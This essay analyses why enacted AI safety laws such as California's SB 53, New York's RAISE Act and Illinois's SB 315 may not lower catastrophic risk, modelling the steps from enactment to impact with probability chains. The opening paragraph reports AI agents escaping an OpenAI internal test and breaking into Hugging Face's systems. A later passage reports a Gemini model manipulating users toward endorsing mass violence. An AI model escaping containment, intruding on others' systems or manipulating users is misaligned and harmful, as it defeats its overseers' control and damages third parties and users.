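# Why an Enacted AI Policy May Not Reduce Risk, and What to Measure Instead

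## The steps between a new policy and lower risk

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from one of its internal tests and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A California law signed in September 2025, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), seemed to cover such an event because it requires companies that train the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Yet a state emergency official told legislators in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) were less firm in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, where they called it "far from clear" that the duty applied.

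SB 53 belongs to a first generation of laws, government institutes and international declarations, most of them from 2023 to 2026, that address the risk of an AI catastrophe, such as a mass-casualty attack planned with an AI system's help or a system that people can no longer control. Each policy is enacted when it becomes official, for example when a governor signs a law, a government creates an institute or a summit adopts a declaration. People who fund or run AI safety advocacy often treat enactments as policy milestones, meaning observable policy events that they count as progress towards lower risk. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to rogue AI systems (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*).

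### Why funders count laws

A charity that pays for malaria nets can estimate the deaths it prevents, because researchers can compare villages that have nets with villages that don't. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, because there is only one world to observe and the catastrophe has not happened in it. A funder would probably see no catastrophe by 2030 whether its grants had cut the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent or had done nothing.

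A funder can measure the results of global health work more easily than those of AI safety work. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) funds both, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists successes from each. The letter credits the health work with saving over 100,000 lives. Its AI entry says that the funder "jumpstarted" a field of research in 2015 and that grantees went on to do important work. It gives no figure for any reduction in risk, and it is hard to see how one could be calculated.

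So funders and advocates read success from earlier events, and a law is an obvious candidate. Encode, a US advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, keeps a list of "recent wins" on its website, and the first three are state laws on advanced AI, from Illinois, New York and California. In Britain the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, counted the commitment to create safety institutes in the UK and the US among developments showing "substantial progress" towards oversight of AI companies. (A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks.)

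There are decent reasons for judging success by enacted laws. A law has a date and a text, it arrives within the life of a grant, and an advocate can usually point to some part in its passage. No agency can enforce a duty that doesn't exist yet. A law can also make the next law easier to pass. Encode's *Our values and priorities* says that industry lobbied a third-party audit requirement out of California's SB 53, and that Encode then lobbied to restore it in Illinois. If that account is right, SB 53 could have been worth the effort even if it never changed developers' conduct in California, but only if the Illinois law changed their conduct.

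Some funders have had these doubts for years. Around the end of 2020, Muehlhauser wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, for what was then Open Philanthropy, that it was difficult to know which "intermediate goals" would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might increase it by shifting the advantage to states with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", and it is more damaging than uncertainty about the size of an effect. In his example, a $1 million grant with a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 40 units. If the grant also had a 20 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm, its expected value would fall to 20 units, and each unit of expected benefit would cost twice as much.

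Muehlhauser had no concrete list of intermediate goals to offer at the time. Some years later, in a forum post titled *lukeprog's quick takes*, he gave examples of "concrete progress" on worst-case AI risks. They included the network of safety institutes, a draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act and export controls on chips. He qualified all of them with "arguably".

### Output, outcome and impact

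People who evaluate public programmes distinguish between outputs, outcomes and impacts, any of which might be called "success". The output is what a policy effort produces, such as a law. The outcome is the resulting change in people's behaviour. The impact is how that change affects the harm the policy was meant to reduce.

Efforts to reduce lead poisoning in Bangladesh show the difference between output, outcome and impact. Researchers identified spices as a key source of exposure, and a national ban on adulterated turmeric followed. The ban is the output, sellers no longer selling the turmeric is the outcome, and less lead in people's blood is the impact. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports that lead levels fell by about 30 percent in tested blood samples. It also calls the passage of a California housing law a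 "major victory" for a grantee, though the law had not yet added the homes it allows. Other fields count outputs too, but new homes can eventually be counted, unlike reductions in AI risk.

For catastrophic risks, the best we can hope to measure is an outcome very close to the impact. Muehlhauser's example is the Nunn-Lugar Act, the 1991 US law that paid for former Soviet states to dismantle their nuclear arsenals. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles. Nobody observed the thefts or launches that it prevented, but nobody can steal a dismantled warhead, so inferring the impact from the outcome requires few assumptions. AI policy has few outcomes like this; a developer that has finished a safety test, for example, still has the model.

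Developers can also change their behaviour without a law requiring it. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, found that Google's Gemini model would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when a user made it directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge, which gives this account in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), funds FAR.AI and so has an interest in the story. Still, this outcome came without any policy milestone. A policy deserves credit only for the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). If developers were going to run a test anyway, a law that requires the test has produced an output but changed little else.

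### One testing rule, step by step

Even a simple legal requirement, such as one that developers test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, lowers the risk of a catastrophe only if nine conditions are met. The legislature must adopt it, the governor or president must sign it, and it must stay in force. An agency must get the money and staff to administer it. The requirement must take effect on time and cover the right cases, and someone must enforce it. Developers must follow it in substance, and the testing must reduce the danger.

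Failure at adoption is easy to see when a bill dies in committee. It is harder to see when the bill passes after "must test" has been weakened to "must publish a description of its testing", because the headline and the bill number stay the same. A governor can also veto a bill, as happened in 2024 to SB 1047, the more demanding predecessor of SB 53. A signed rule can still be repealed, struck down in court, or pre-empted, meaning that a higher level of government overrides it, as Congress could do to state AI laws.

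The rule then needs people in government who can read the test results and tell a thorough test from a weak one, and such people are scarce. Founders Pledge argues that without that capacity "mandates produce the appearance of safety rather than the substance", though the funder was explaining its own grants and could be expected to stress the gap they fill. Two of those grants, worth $700,000 together, paid outside groups to develop tests for manipulation on behalf of the EU's AI Office. The office was therefore relying on charitable funding for some of its tests shortly before its binding powers over the most capable models were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

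The implementation lag is the time between a policy's enactment and the date when its duties apply and an agency can enforce them. Some lag is useful because the agency needs time to write rules and developers need time to set up procedures. The testing rule fails at this step if the legislature keeps postponing the date, or if the models it was worried about are released during the lag. Two years is an ordinary lag in building regulation, but it spans several generations of AI models.

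A duty also has a trigger, the condition that must hold before it applies. Our rule might cover only frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, defined by a computing-power threshold. A dangerous model could escape the rule if the threshold is too high, while the agency could receive more reports about harmless models than it can handle if the threshold is too low. Timing matters as much as the threshold. Our rule requires testing before release, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during a pre-release test. OpenAI was doing what the rule would require, and the testing itself led to the harm. Arnold and Llerena expect this to recur, because developers tend to be the earliest users of their own models and often run versions more capable than the public ones, sometimes with fewer safeguards. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Fortune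 (2026) reported that the company asked for SB 53 to require monitoring of models while they are still being trained or evaluated.

If the trigger works but a developer skips the test anyway, the developer can be penalized only if someone finds out. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. A testing rule built the same way would catch a developer only if somebody disclosed the skipped test. Its enforcement record would also be hard to interpret, since an absence of penalties could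 mean that every developer complied or that the agency wasn't checking.

The next failure is symbolic compliance, in which a developer meets a rule's formal demands without changing the conduct the rule was meant to change. For example, it might run an easy test in the last week before launch, using a team with no power to delay the release. A law's wording can encourage this. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a law attaches reporting duties to a risk assessment but sets no minimum standard for it, a company has a reason to assess less carefully, or not at all. They also cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which argues that tying assessments to release dates creates pressure to rush them.

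Finally, even honest testing may not reduce the risk. The test may miss the dangerous ability, or the danger may come from a developer in another country. Even if the test works perfectly and returns an alarming result, our rule doesn't say what must happen next, so the developer need not hold the model back. Many real provisions also require information without requiring anyone to act on it. They can still be worth having, but their benefit depends on somebody acting on the information. Arnold and Llerena make the same point about incident reports. If the reports go to a state agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit.

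The steps do not always happen in order. Developers sometimes change their practice well before a law binds them because they expect it, and a legislature can go back and fix a bad trigger. Even so, enactment removes the doubt about only the first two of the nine steps, and a modest doubt at each step adds up to a large doubt about the last one.

### Young policies and failed ones

Much of this chain takes years, so almost any policy will look inadequate if judged early. Judging each step separately, by whether its evidence is due yet, avoids this problem. Before the due date, missing evidence doesn't show that the policy has failed at that step. The policy has failed there if the date has passed and nothing has happened, or if a case arose that the step should have handled but didn't.

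Animal welfare groups already keep records like this. Many food companies have promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a given year, and the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that tracks these promises, reported that companies had fulfilled 92 percent of those with deadlines of 2024 or earlier. The figure excludes promises with later deadlines. Coefficient Giving expects the share to drop as the 2025 deadlines come due, a forecast that requires a record of the deadlines.

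By this test, it is too early in December 2026 to judge whether SB 53 has made developers more careful. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, described California in November as still at the beginning of implementation. The state had yet to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed their published safety frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. According to the report, the law's immediate purpose is to generate evidence for later policy, so the fair early question is whether the state has learned anything from it. It is also too soon to read much into the number of fines under the EU's AI Act, four months after the date set for enforcement powers to begin, or to say whether the audits required by Illinois's 2026 law find problems that companies would have missed.

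Other judgments can be made now. A real case has already tested the wording of SB 53's incident trigger, and the result does not depend on how the rest of the law develops. Postponement is a failure of timing on the day it happens, whatever the policy achieves afterwards. Colorado enacted its law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024 but put off its provisions until at least June 2026. In March 2026, nearly two years after enactment, the law still imposed no duties on anyone, so Curl and Rozenshtein wrote that its practical effect "remains to be seen".

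California's SB 53, a transparency law, fits neither description. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. Her statement doesn't prove that companies are breaking the law, but if the chair of the responsible committee can't tell whether they are complying, more time alone may not help.

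Waiting for more evidence also has a downside when the technology moves this fast. Ziosi describes an evidence dilemma in which governments that act too soon may entrench ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. A funder deciding whether to back the next bill faces a smaller version of this dilemma. A policy's impact on risk may never be observable, so the practical choice is which earlier step to wait for, and until what date.

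## How much a passed bill tells us

Suppose a legislature has enacted the testing rule from the previous section. The chance that the rule will reduce risk is roughly the chance that every remaining step succeeds, which we find by multiplying the probabilities of those steps. The table below uses six steps, with enforcement and compliance combined into one. The percentages are invented for illustration. Each is a conditional probability, the chance that a step succeeds if all the steps above it have.

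| Step after enactment | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The law stays in force | 90% | 90% |
| An agency gets money and staff | 80% | 72% |
| The duties take effect in time to matter | 80% | 58% |
| The trigger covers the right cases | 70% | 40% |
| Developers comply in substance | 60% | 24% |
| The testing reduces the danger | 50% | 12% |

In symbols, E stands for enactment, S1 to S6 for the steps and the vertical bar for "given":

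P(risk falls | E) = P(S1 | E) × P(S2 | E, S1) × … × P(S6 | E, S1, …, S5)

No step in the table has worse odds than a coin toss, yet the rule has only a 12 percent chance of reducing risk.

It is easy to put the wrong numbers into this formula. Developers are more likely to comply when the agency has staff, so suppose the chance of compliance is 60 percent with a staffed agency and 10 percent without one. Weighted by how likely each case is, the average is 50 percent. A forecaster who multiplied by 50 percent instead of 60 would count the chance of an unstaffed agency twice and get a final estimate of 10 percent instead of 12. The formula also omits routes to lower risk that skip a step, such as developers changing their practice before the law binds them, and a full estimate would add the chance of those.

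A funder who could improve any one step by ten percentage points should pick the weakest. Raising the last step from 50 to 60 percent lifts the total from 12.1 to 14.5 percent, while raising the first from 90 to 100 percent lifts it only to 13.4 percent. The total grows in proportion to each step, and ten points is a larger share of 50 than of 90. But the weakest step may be the hardest to improve. If the same grant could add ten points to the chance of a staffed agency but only three to the chance that testing works, spending it on staffing would raise the total more, to 13.6 percent rather than 12.8.

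### Seventy agreements in Oakland

The best-known use of this arithmetic is in *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published in 1973), a study of a US Economic Development Administration (EDA) project in Oakland, California. The agency was to pay for a hangar and a terminal, and a private company would then expand and hire minority workers. Congress had provided the money, local officials seemed to be in favour and there was little open conflict. Yet "after several years, almost nothing had happened on the ground", according to O'Toole's retrospective on the book, *The EDA in Oakland* (2011). Pressman and Wildavsky found an undramatic cause, which was that the project needed a great many participants to give their approval and then stick to what they had agreed.

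They counted 70 agreements that the project needed. If each agreement independently had an 80 percent chance of being reached, the chance of reaching all 70 would be about one in six million. Even at 99 percent each, the project would be slightly more likely to fail than to succeed.

Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that this calculation was too gloomy, because it gives everyone one chance to agree and treats each decision as unrelated to the others. Officials who are refused can make a new offer. They can also bundle several decisions into one package, or build momentum so that each agreement makes the next more likely. The table shows how much repeated attempts alone would help if each had the same chance of success as the first.

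| Chance of agreement per attempt | All 70, one attempt each | Up to two attempts each | Up to three attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.00002% | 6% | 57% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 49% | 93% |
| 95% | 3% | 84% | 99% |
| 99% | 49% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Bundling helps too. If officials could combine the 70 agreements into ten packages, each with an 80 percent chance, the project would have an 11 percent chance even without second attempts. Momentum can also help. Suppose only the first ten agreements were hard, at 80 percent each, and because they succeeded, each of the remaining 60 agreements then had a 99 percent chance. The chance of completion would be 6 percent. Bowen also listed the less comfortable tactic of cutting the policy down until it needs fewer agreements, which makes completion more likely but leaves a smaller policy.

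Second attempts also improve the testing rule's odds of reducing risk, though not at every step. A legislature can fund the agency a year late, amend a bad trigger or give regulators new powers after a developer evades the rule. If each of those three steps gets a second attempt with the same odds as the first, the rule's chance of reducing risk rises from 12 to 26 percent, but I would be wary of the higher figure.

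Whatever blocked the first attempt, such as industry opposition, is often still there for the second. If second attempts are only half as likely to succeed as first ones, the total is 18 percent. Someone also has to notice that a step has failed before anyone can retry it, and a retry can't make up the time lost to a late start.

Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, made the more basic objection that he found no empirical basis for the probabilities in the Oakland calculation, and that the model fits only one special case of how governments carry out policies. The same objection applies to the 12 percent above, because nobody has measured how often AI laws get through each step, and there are too few such laws to measure it. The calculation can still show which step affects an estimate most, but there is little reason to trust the total.

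Even the Oakland result was open to argument. *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy* (Miernyk, 1977) reports that the EDA had spent more than $26 million on 53 projects in the city by the end of 1972. The mayor wrote to the New York Times that a terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40 percent of them for minority workers. Miernyk could not settle the question, because the regular employment figures covered five counties, too large an area for the effect of a few projects to show.

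### Passage as evidence

So far the calculation has started from enactment. Enactment is also evidence, because a bill's passage may indicate what kind of bill it was. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence. It is the chance of seeing the milestone if the policy will work, divided by the chance of seeing it if the policy will not. A ratio of 1 means that seeing the milestone doesn't change the odds that the policy will work, and a ratio below 1 means that it lowers them.

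Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI bills would reduce risk if enacted and 800 would not. Legislatures pass 10 percent of the useful bills and 30 percent of the useless ones, because useless bills threaten nobody and attract less opposition. That gives 20 useful laws and 240 useless ones. A bill picked at random has a 20 percent chance of being useful before the vote, but a bill that has passed has a 20 in 260 chance, or about 8 percent.

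Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the same answer. It multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. The prior odds were 1 to 4 and the ratio is 10 percent over 30 percent, or one third, so the new odds are 1 to 12. If useful bills were twice as likely to pass as useless ones, the odds would improve to 1 to 2, and a passed bill would have a 33 percent chance of being useful.

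An advocate could fairly object that passage is still good news in the first example. Before the vote, a bill had a 2 percent chance of both passing and reducing risk (20 of the 1,000 bills). Once enacted, it has an 8 percent chance of reducing risk. Passage makes the bill more likely to reduce risk, since a bill that dies can't, even though it also makes it less likely that the bill was any good.

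Evaluators use similar reasoning in process tracing, a method for studying single cases without a comparison group. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, they first ask what traces a programme would leave if it worked as its designers expected, then raise or lower their confidence depending on what they find. Passage is a trace that both working and useless laws leave. We therefore learn much more about a bill's direct effect from its defeat than from its passage.

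The best evidence on whether useful bills pass less often comes from environmental law. Zeckhauser (1981), in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, reviewed ten major US environmental proposals from 1970 to 1977. Every bill that passed tried to soften the costs for those it would hurt, and the failed proposals generally did less of this. Sponsors offered compensation, phased in the duties or left it unclear who would bear the cost. Ten proposals are a small sample, and Zeckhauser did not measure how well the softened laws worked, so some of them may have worked well.

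Vagueness can win votes for an AI bill. In Zeckhauser's example, a firm lobbies against a bill only if it expects to lose at least $100,000. If the bill names one firm that must pay $200,000, that firm will fight it. If the bill leaves unclear which of three firms must pay, and each sees a one-in-three chance, each expects to lose about $67,000 and none of them fights. Whether or not anyone wanted the ambiguity, an agency must eventually decide who pays, so the question comes back after enactment, as it did with the scope of SB 53.

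For this reason Zeckhauser suggested splitting a policy's chance of success into the chances that it passes, that an agency implements it and that it survives in court. He noted that a bill with a better chance of passing might have a worse chance of being implemented.

The EDA itself had a history of this kind. During the 1950s, sponsors in Congress repeatedly failed to pass a bill to help depressed industrial areas. They broadened it to include rural areas, and President Kennedy signed it in 1961. The EDA took over the work in 1965 and had to spread its money widely, partly because members of Congress wanted something for their own districts. Miernyk classified $861 million of the agency's public works spending up to 1972. About 79 percent went to local amenities, including many water and sewer systems, and only 7 percent went to projects directly linked to a particular business activity.

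### Strong bills and weak bills

Suppose a funder can back one of two campaigns that cost the same. The strong bill has a 10 percent chance of passing and would reduce risk by 5 units. The weak bill has a 60 percent chance and would reduce risk by 0.5 units. The units are arbitrary, and both reductions already allow for failures after enactment. On average, the strong bill reduces risk by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units and the weak one by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The strong bill is therefore the better choice for reducing risk, but a funder who rewards passage will back the weak one because it is six times as likely to pass.

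Backing more bills doesn't remove the problem. A funder who backed ten strong bills, each with an independent chance of passing, would expect one to pass and would have a 35 percent chance of seeing none pass. A funder who backed ten weak bills would expect about six to pass. The second funder would have more laws to report but would reduce risk by an average of 3 units instead of 5.

Advocates respond to what funders reward. If a group's next grant depends on a win, it has reason to choose a bill that faces little opposition and to accept whatever amendments will get it passed. Accepting an amendment is often right. One that quadruples a bill's chance of passing is worth accepting if it leaves more than a quarter of the benefit. For the strong bill, that means raising the chance of passing from 10 to 40 percent while keeping more than 1.25 of the 5 units of benefit. But a group that gets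 paid for passage has no reason to check how much benefit remains, since any amendment that helps the bill pass also helps the group.

There is also less reason to plan for what happens after a bill passes. The Funders' Committee for Civic Participation, a US network of grantmakers, warned in *What Happens After the "Win"?* that funders and others can focus so much on winning campaigns on money in politics that later steps "take a backseat". Bellwether (2026), in a guide to issue campaigns, calls implementation "the chasm between a win and a win delivering real value". These are practitioners' observations, and neither source measures how often later steps are neglected, but they suggest that the problem is not limited to AI.

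But the preference for the strong bill disappears if the bill's chance of passing is 6 percent instead of 10, and I doubt anyone can reliably tell those apart.

It also disappears if the 5 units turn out to be 3. Funders who favour ambitious bills can fool themselves about both numbers, and those who favour wins can ignore the second. A partial remedy is to write down, before the campaign starts, how much of the expected benefit depends on each provision, and to revise the estimate whenever an amendment removes a provision.

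### When the weak bill is the better start

A weak law may be worth more than its direct effect if legislators can strengthen it later. The table compares plans over two legislative sessions, using the same two bills and ignoring any harm from delay. In the last two rows, advocates try the strong bill in the second session if the weak one fails in the first.

| Plan | Expected risk reduction |
|---|---|
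| Try the strong bill, and try it again if it fails | 0.95 units |
| Try the strong bill, then the weak one if it fails | 0.77 units |
| Pass the weak bill, then a 10% chance of raising it to full strength | 0.77 units |
| Pass the weak bill, then a 30% chance of raising it to full strength | 1.31 units |

Starting with the weak bill is better than trying twice for the strong one if the weak law raises the later chance of a strong law from 10 percent to about 17 percent or more. It could give officials evidence and experience, or show companies that the rules are tolerable. By Encode's account, the audit requirement was dropped from California's bill and returned in Illinois, which would be an example across two states. If the weak law instead makes legislators feel that they have dealt with the subject, the later chance falls below 10 percent and it is better to start with the strong bill.

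Zeckhauser expected that a first step should usually be smaller when further steps are possible. In one of his models, halving the size of a step cuts the chance of being stopped to a quarter of what it was. A full step with a 40 percent chance of being stopped would succeed 60 percent of the time, whereas two half-steps, each with a 10 percent chance of being stopped, would both succeed 81 percent of the time. But the model assumes that each gain is permanent, and that nobody opposes or supports a step because of what might come after it.

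Zeckhauser's own cases suggest that companies do look ahead. The pesticide industry wanted a federal law in 1972 rather than a stricter one later. Industry favoured the Noise Control Act of the same year over a patchwork of state and regional rules or a stricter federal bill in future. A weak federal AI law that pre-empted stronger state laws could appeal to developers for the same reasons, and it could increase risk even though it would count as a milestone.

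Legislators who keep pushing for a stronger bill sometimes get it passed. Congress passed a strip mining law in 1977, on the fourth attempt, when the new administration supported it and the industry had come to see it as inevitable. The sponsors still made large concessions, limiting the law to coal and exempting small operators until 1979. A funder who paid only for passage would have seen no result from the first three attempts.

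## Bills vetoed, weakened or overridden

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Its advocates could report a win for about a month, until Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September. Since 2024, several state AI bills have been vetoed or have lost their strongest provisions before a governor signed them. Congress can also pre-empt state laws that have already been enacted, and its members have repeatedly tried to do this to the remaining AI laws.

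### The veto of SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047 to cover models that cost more than $100 million to develop or that needed very large amounts of computing power to train. Their developers would have had to write, publish and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down quickly and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

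The bill would have let the state fine a developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and up to 30 percent for later violations, according to Legal Dive, a news site for company lawyers. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the maximum fines would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, endorsed it.

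In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols. But he objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which "could give the public a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill did not consider where a model was used, and so would apply strict standards even to the basic functions of a large system. He wrote that any California law had to be based on empirical evidence about where AI was heading, and that this one might hold back useful innovation.

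Few of the bill's supporters believed Newsom's objection about size. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued on thezvi that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that also covered smaller models, and noted that Newsom had earlier worried about a "chilling effect" on small companies. The journalist Kelsey Piper attributed the veto to lobbying. Mowshowitz found one commentator, the policy writer Dean Ball, who took at least some of Newsom's explanation as sincere. In reply to the objection about uses, Mowshowitz argued that a general-purpose model can be turned to almost any task once it is public, so rules about particular uses come too late, and only the developer can prevent the worst outcomes.

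Newsom's motives for the veto can't be known for certain, but the law he signed a year later, SB 53, is better evidence of them than his veto message. SB 53 also applies only to a few large companies and their most advanced models, and it also regulates developers instead of uses. The veto message objected to both features, but neither stopped him from signing SB 53. A narrow scope may matter less in a law that demands less, but then the vetoed bill's demands were the real obstacle. An advocate who took the veto message at face value would have drafted a broader bill.

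### What was left in SB 53

Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), by CalMatters reporter Jeanne Kuang, describes SB 53 as a compromise that requires transparency instead of regulatory control. The table compares the two texts.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models costing over $100 million or needing very large computing power | Developers of the largest models, with the main duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
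| Safety protocol | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Release of a dangerous model | Barred if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No bar |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports to the state | Required | Required |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
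| Liability for harm | Clearer grounds to sue | Nothing new |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Dedicated state board | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Property damage that counts as catastrophic | $500 million, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | More than $1 billion |

Most of the surviving provisions concern information. Developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report certain incidents to the state, and their employees can raise concerns. Almost every provision that would have let an outsider check a developer's account or stop a release is gone. The maximum fine for a first violation falls by 90 percent for a model that cost $100 million in computing, and by more for a model that cost more.

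Not everyone regards this as a loss. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Mowshowitz had himself described SB 1047 as centrally a transparency bill that would mainly make developers publish a protocol and stick to it. If he was right, SB 53 kept the most important provision, but it kept little of SB 1047's value if that value lay in having somebody other than the developer check the protocol.

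SB 53 also changed substantially in the legislature. It began as a smaller bill that protected whistleblowers and set up a public computing cluster. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener added transparency and incident-reporting duties, which he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. By the time Newsom signed the bill in September, legislators had weakened it after lobbying by the tech industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). A tracker that logged only the bill's status ("introduced", "passed", "signed") would have shown steady progress and missed both changes.

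### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. That version barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the bar on deployment and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. They also added an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, but they mostly brought the act into line with SB 53.

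The bill was weakened after it passed, which is easy to overlook. The June and December versions had the same name but were rather different. The threat of a veto gave the governor enough leverage to rewrite the bill without vetoing it.

Illinois, by contrast, enacted a stricter law. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, found that the state's SB 315 closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, but adds requirements. The main one is that developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this duty "a significant step further" than the other two states had gone. SB 315 also strengthens companies' internal channels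 for employees to report concerns.

The audit requirement, reported as a national first, has limits. It begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law and two years after SB 1047's audits would have started (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audit tests compliance, so a company that follows its own weak safety plan could get a clean report. The maximum penalties match New York's, and a $1 million penalty would be 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that must have an audit. SB 315 also pre-empts local rules, so Chicago, for example, cannot pass a stricter AI law.

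Colorado's governor signed a law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but legislators repealed it before its duties took effect. They had first postponed those duties from February to the end of June 2026. Then, on 14 May 2026, SB 26-189 repealed and replaced the law, with a compliance date of 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Counting enactments would give Colorado two AI laws in two years, although neither had imposed a duty on anyone by December 2026.

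PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) reads the new law more favorably, as a shift of focus from the technology to the real-world results of using it. A narrower law that takes effect could easily do more good than a broad one that legislators keep postponing. But nobody can test that before 2027, and in the meantime the people who campaigned for the 2024 text can't claim its provisions as results.

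### Attempts to override the states

Congress could displace the California, New York and Illinois laws with a single act. A strong federal standard would cover developers in all fifty states, but a weak one that dropped the Illinois audit would leave the country with less oversight than it has now.

The first big attempt to stop states from regulating AI failed in the summer of 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the provision from President Trump's budget bill. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language. In December, Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

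An executive order is much weaker than a statute. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal pre-emption move since that December and argues that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). State legislators do not seem to have been deterred. Six months after Trump's warning, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). Illinois passed its law after that. In July 2026 the administration published a proposal against state AI laws that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado had already repealed (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

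Congress is the more serious threat, and the terms of the bargain there have changed quickly. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft framework that would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). If Congress had passed such a ban that year, and if it had covered SB 315, it would have lasted into 2029 and blocked the first Illinois audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

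In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would have required audits, incident reports and risk assessments under uniform national standards, to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That month Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards. They wanted federal law to set minimum standards that states could add to, and urged Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

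By 4 December 2026 there were three serious federal proposals on frontier AI, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that none of them would pre-empt stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would require:

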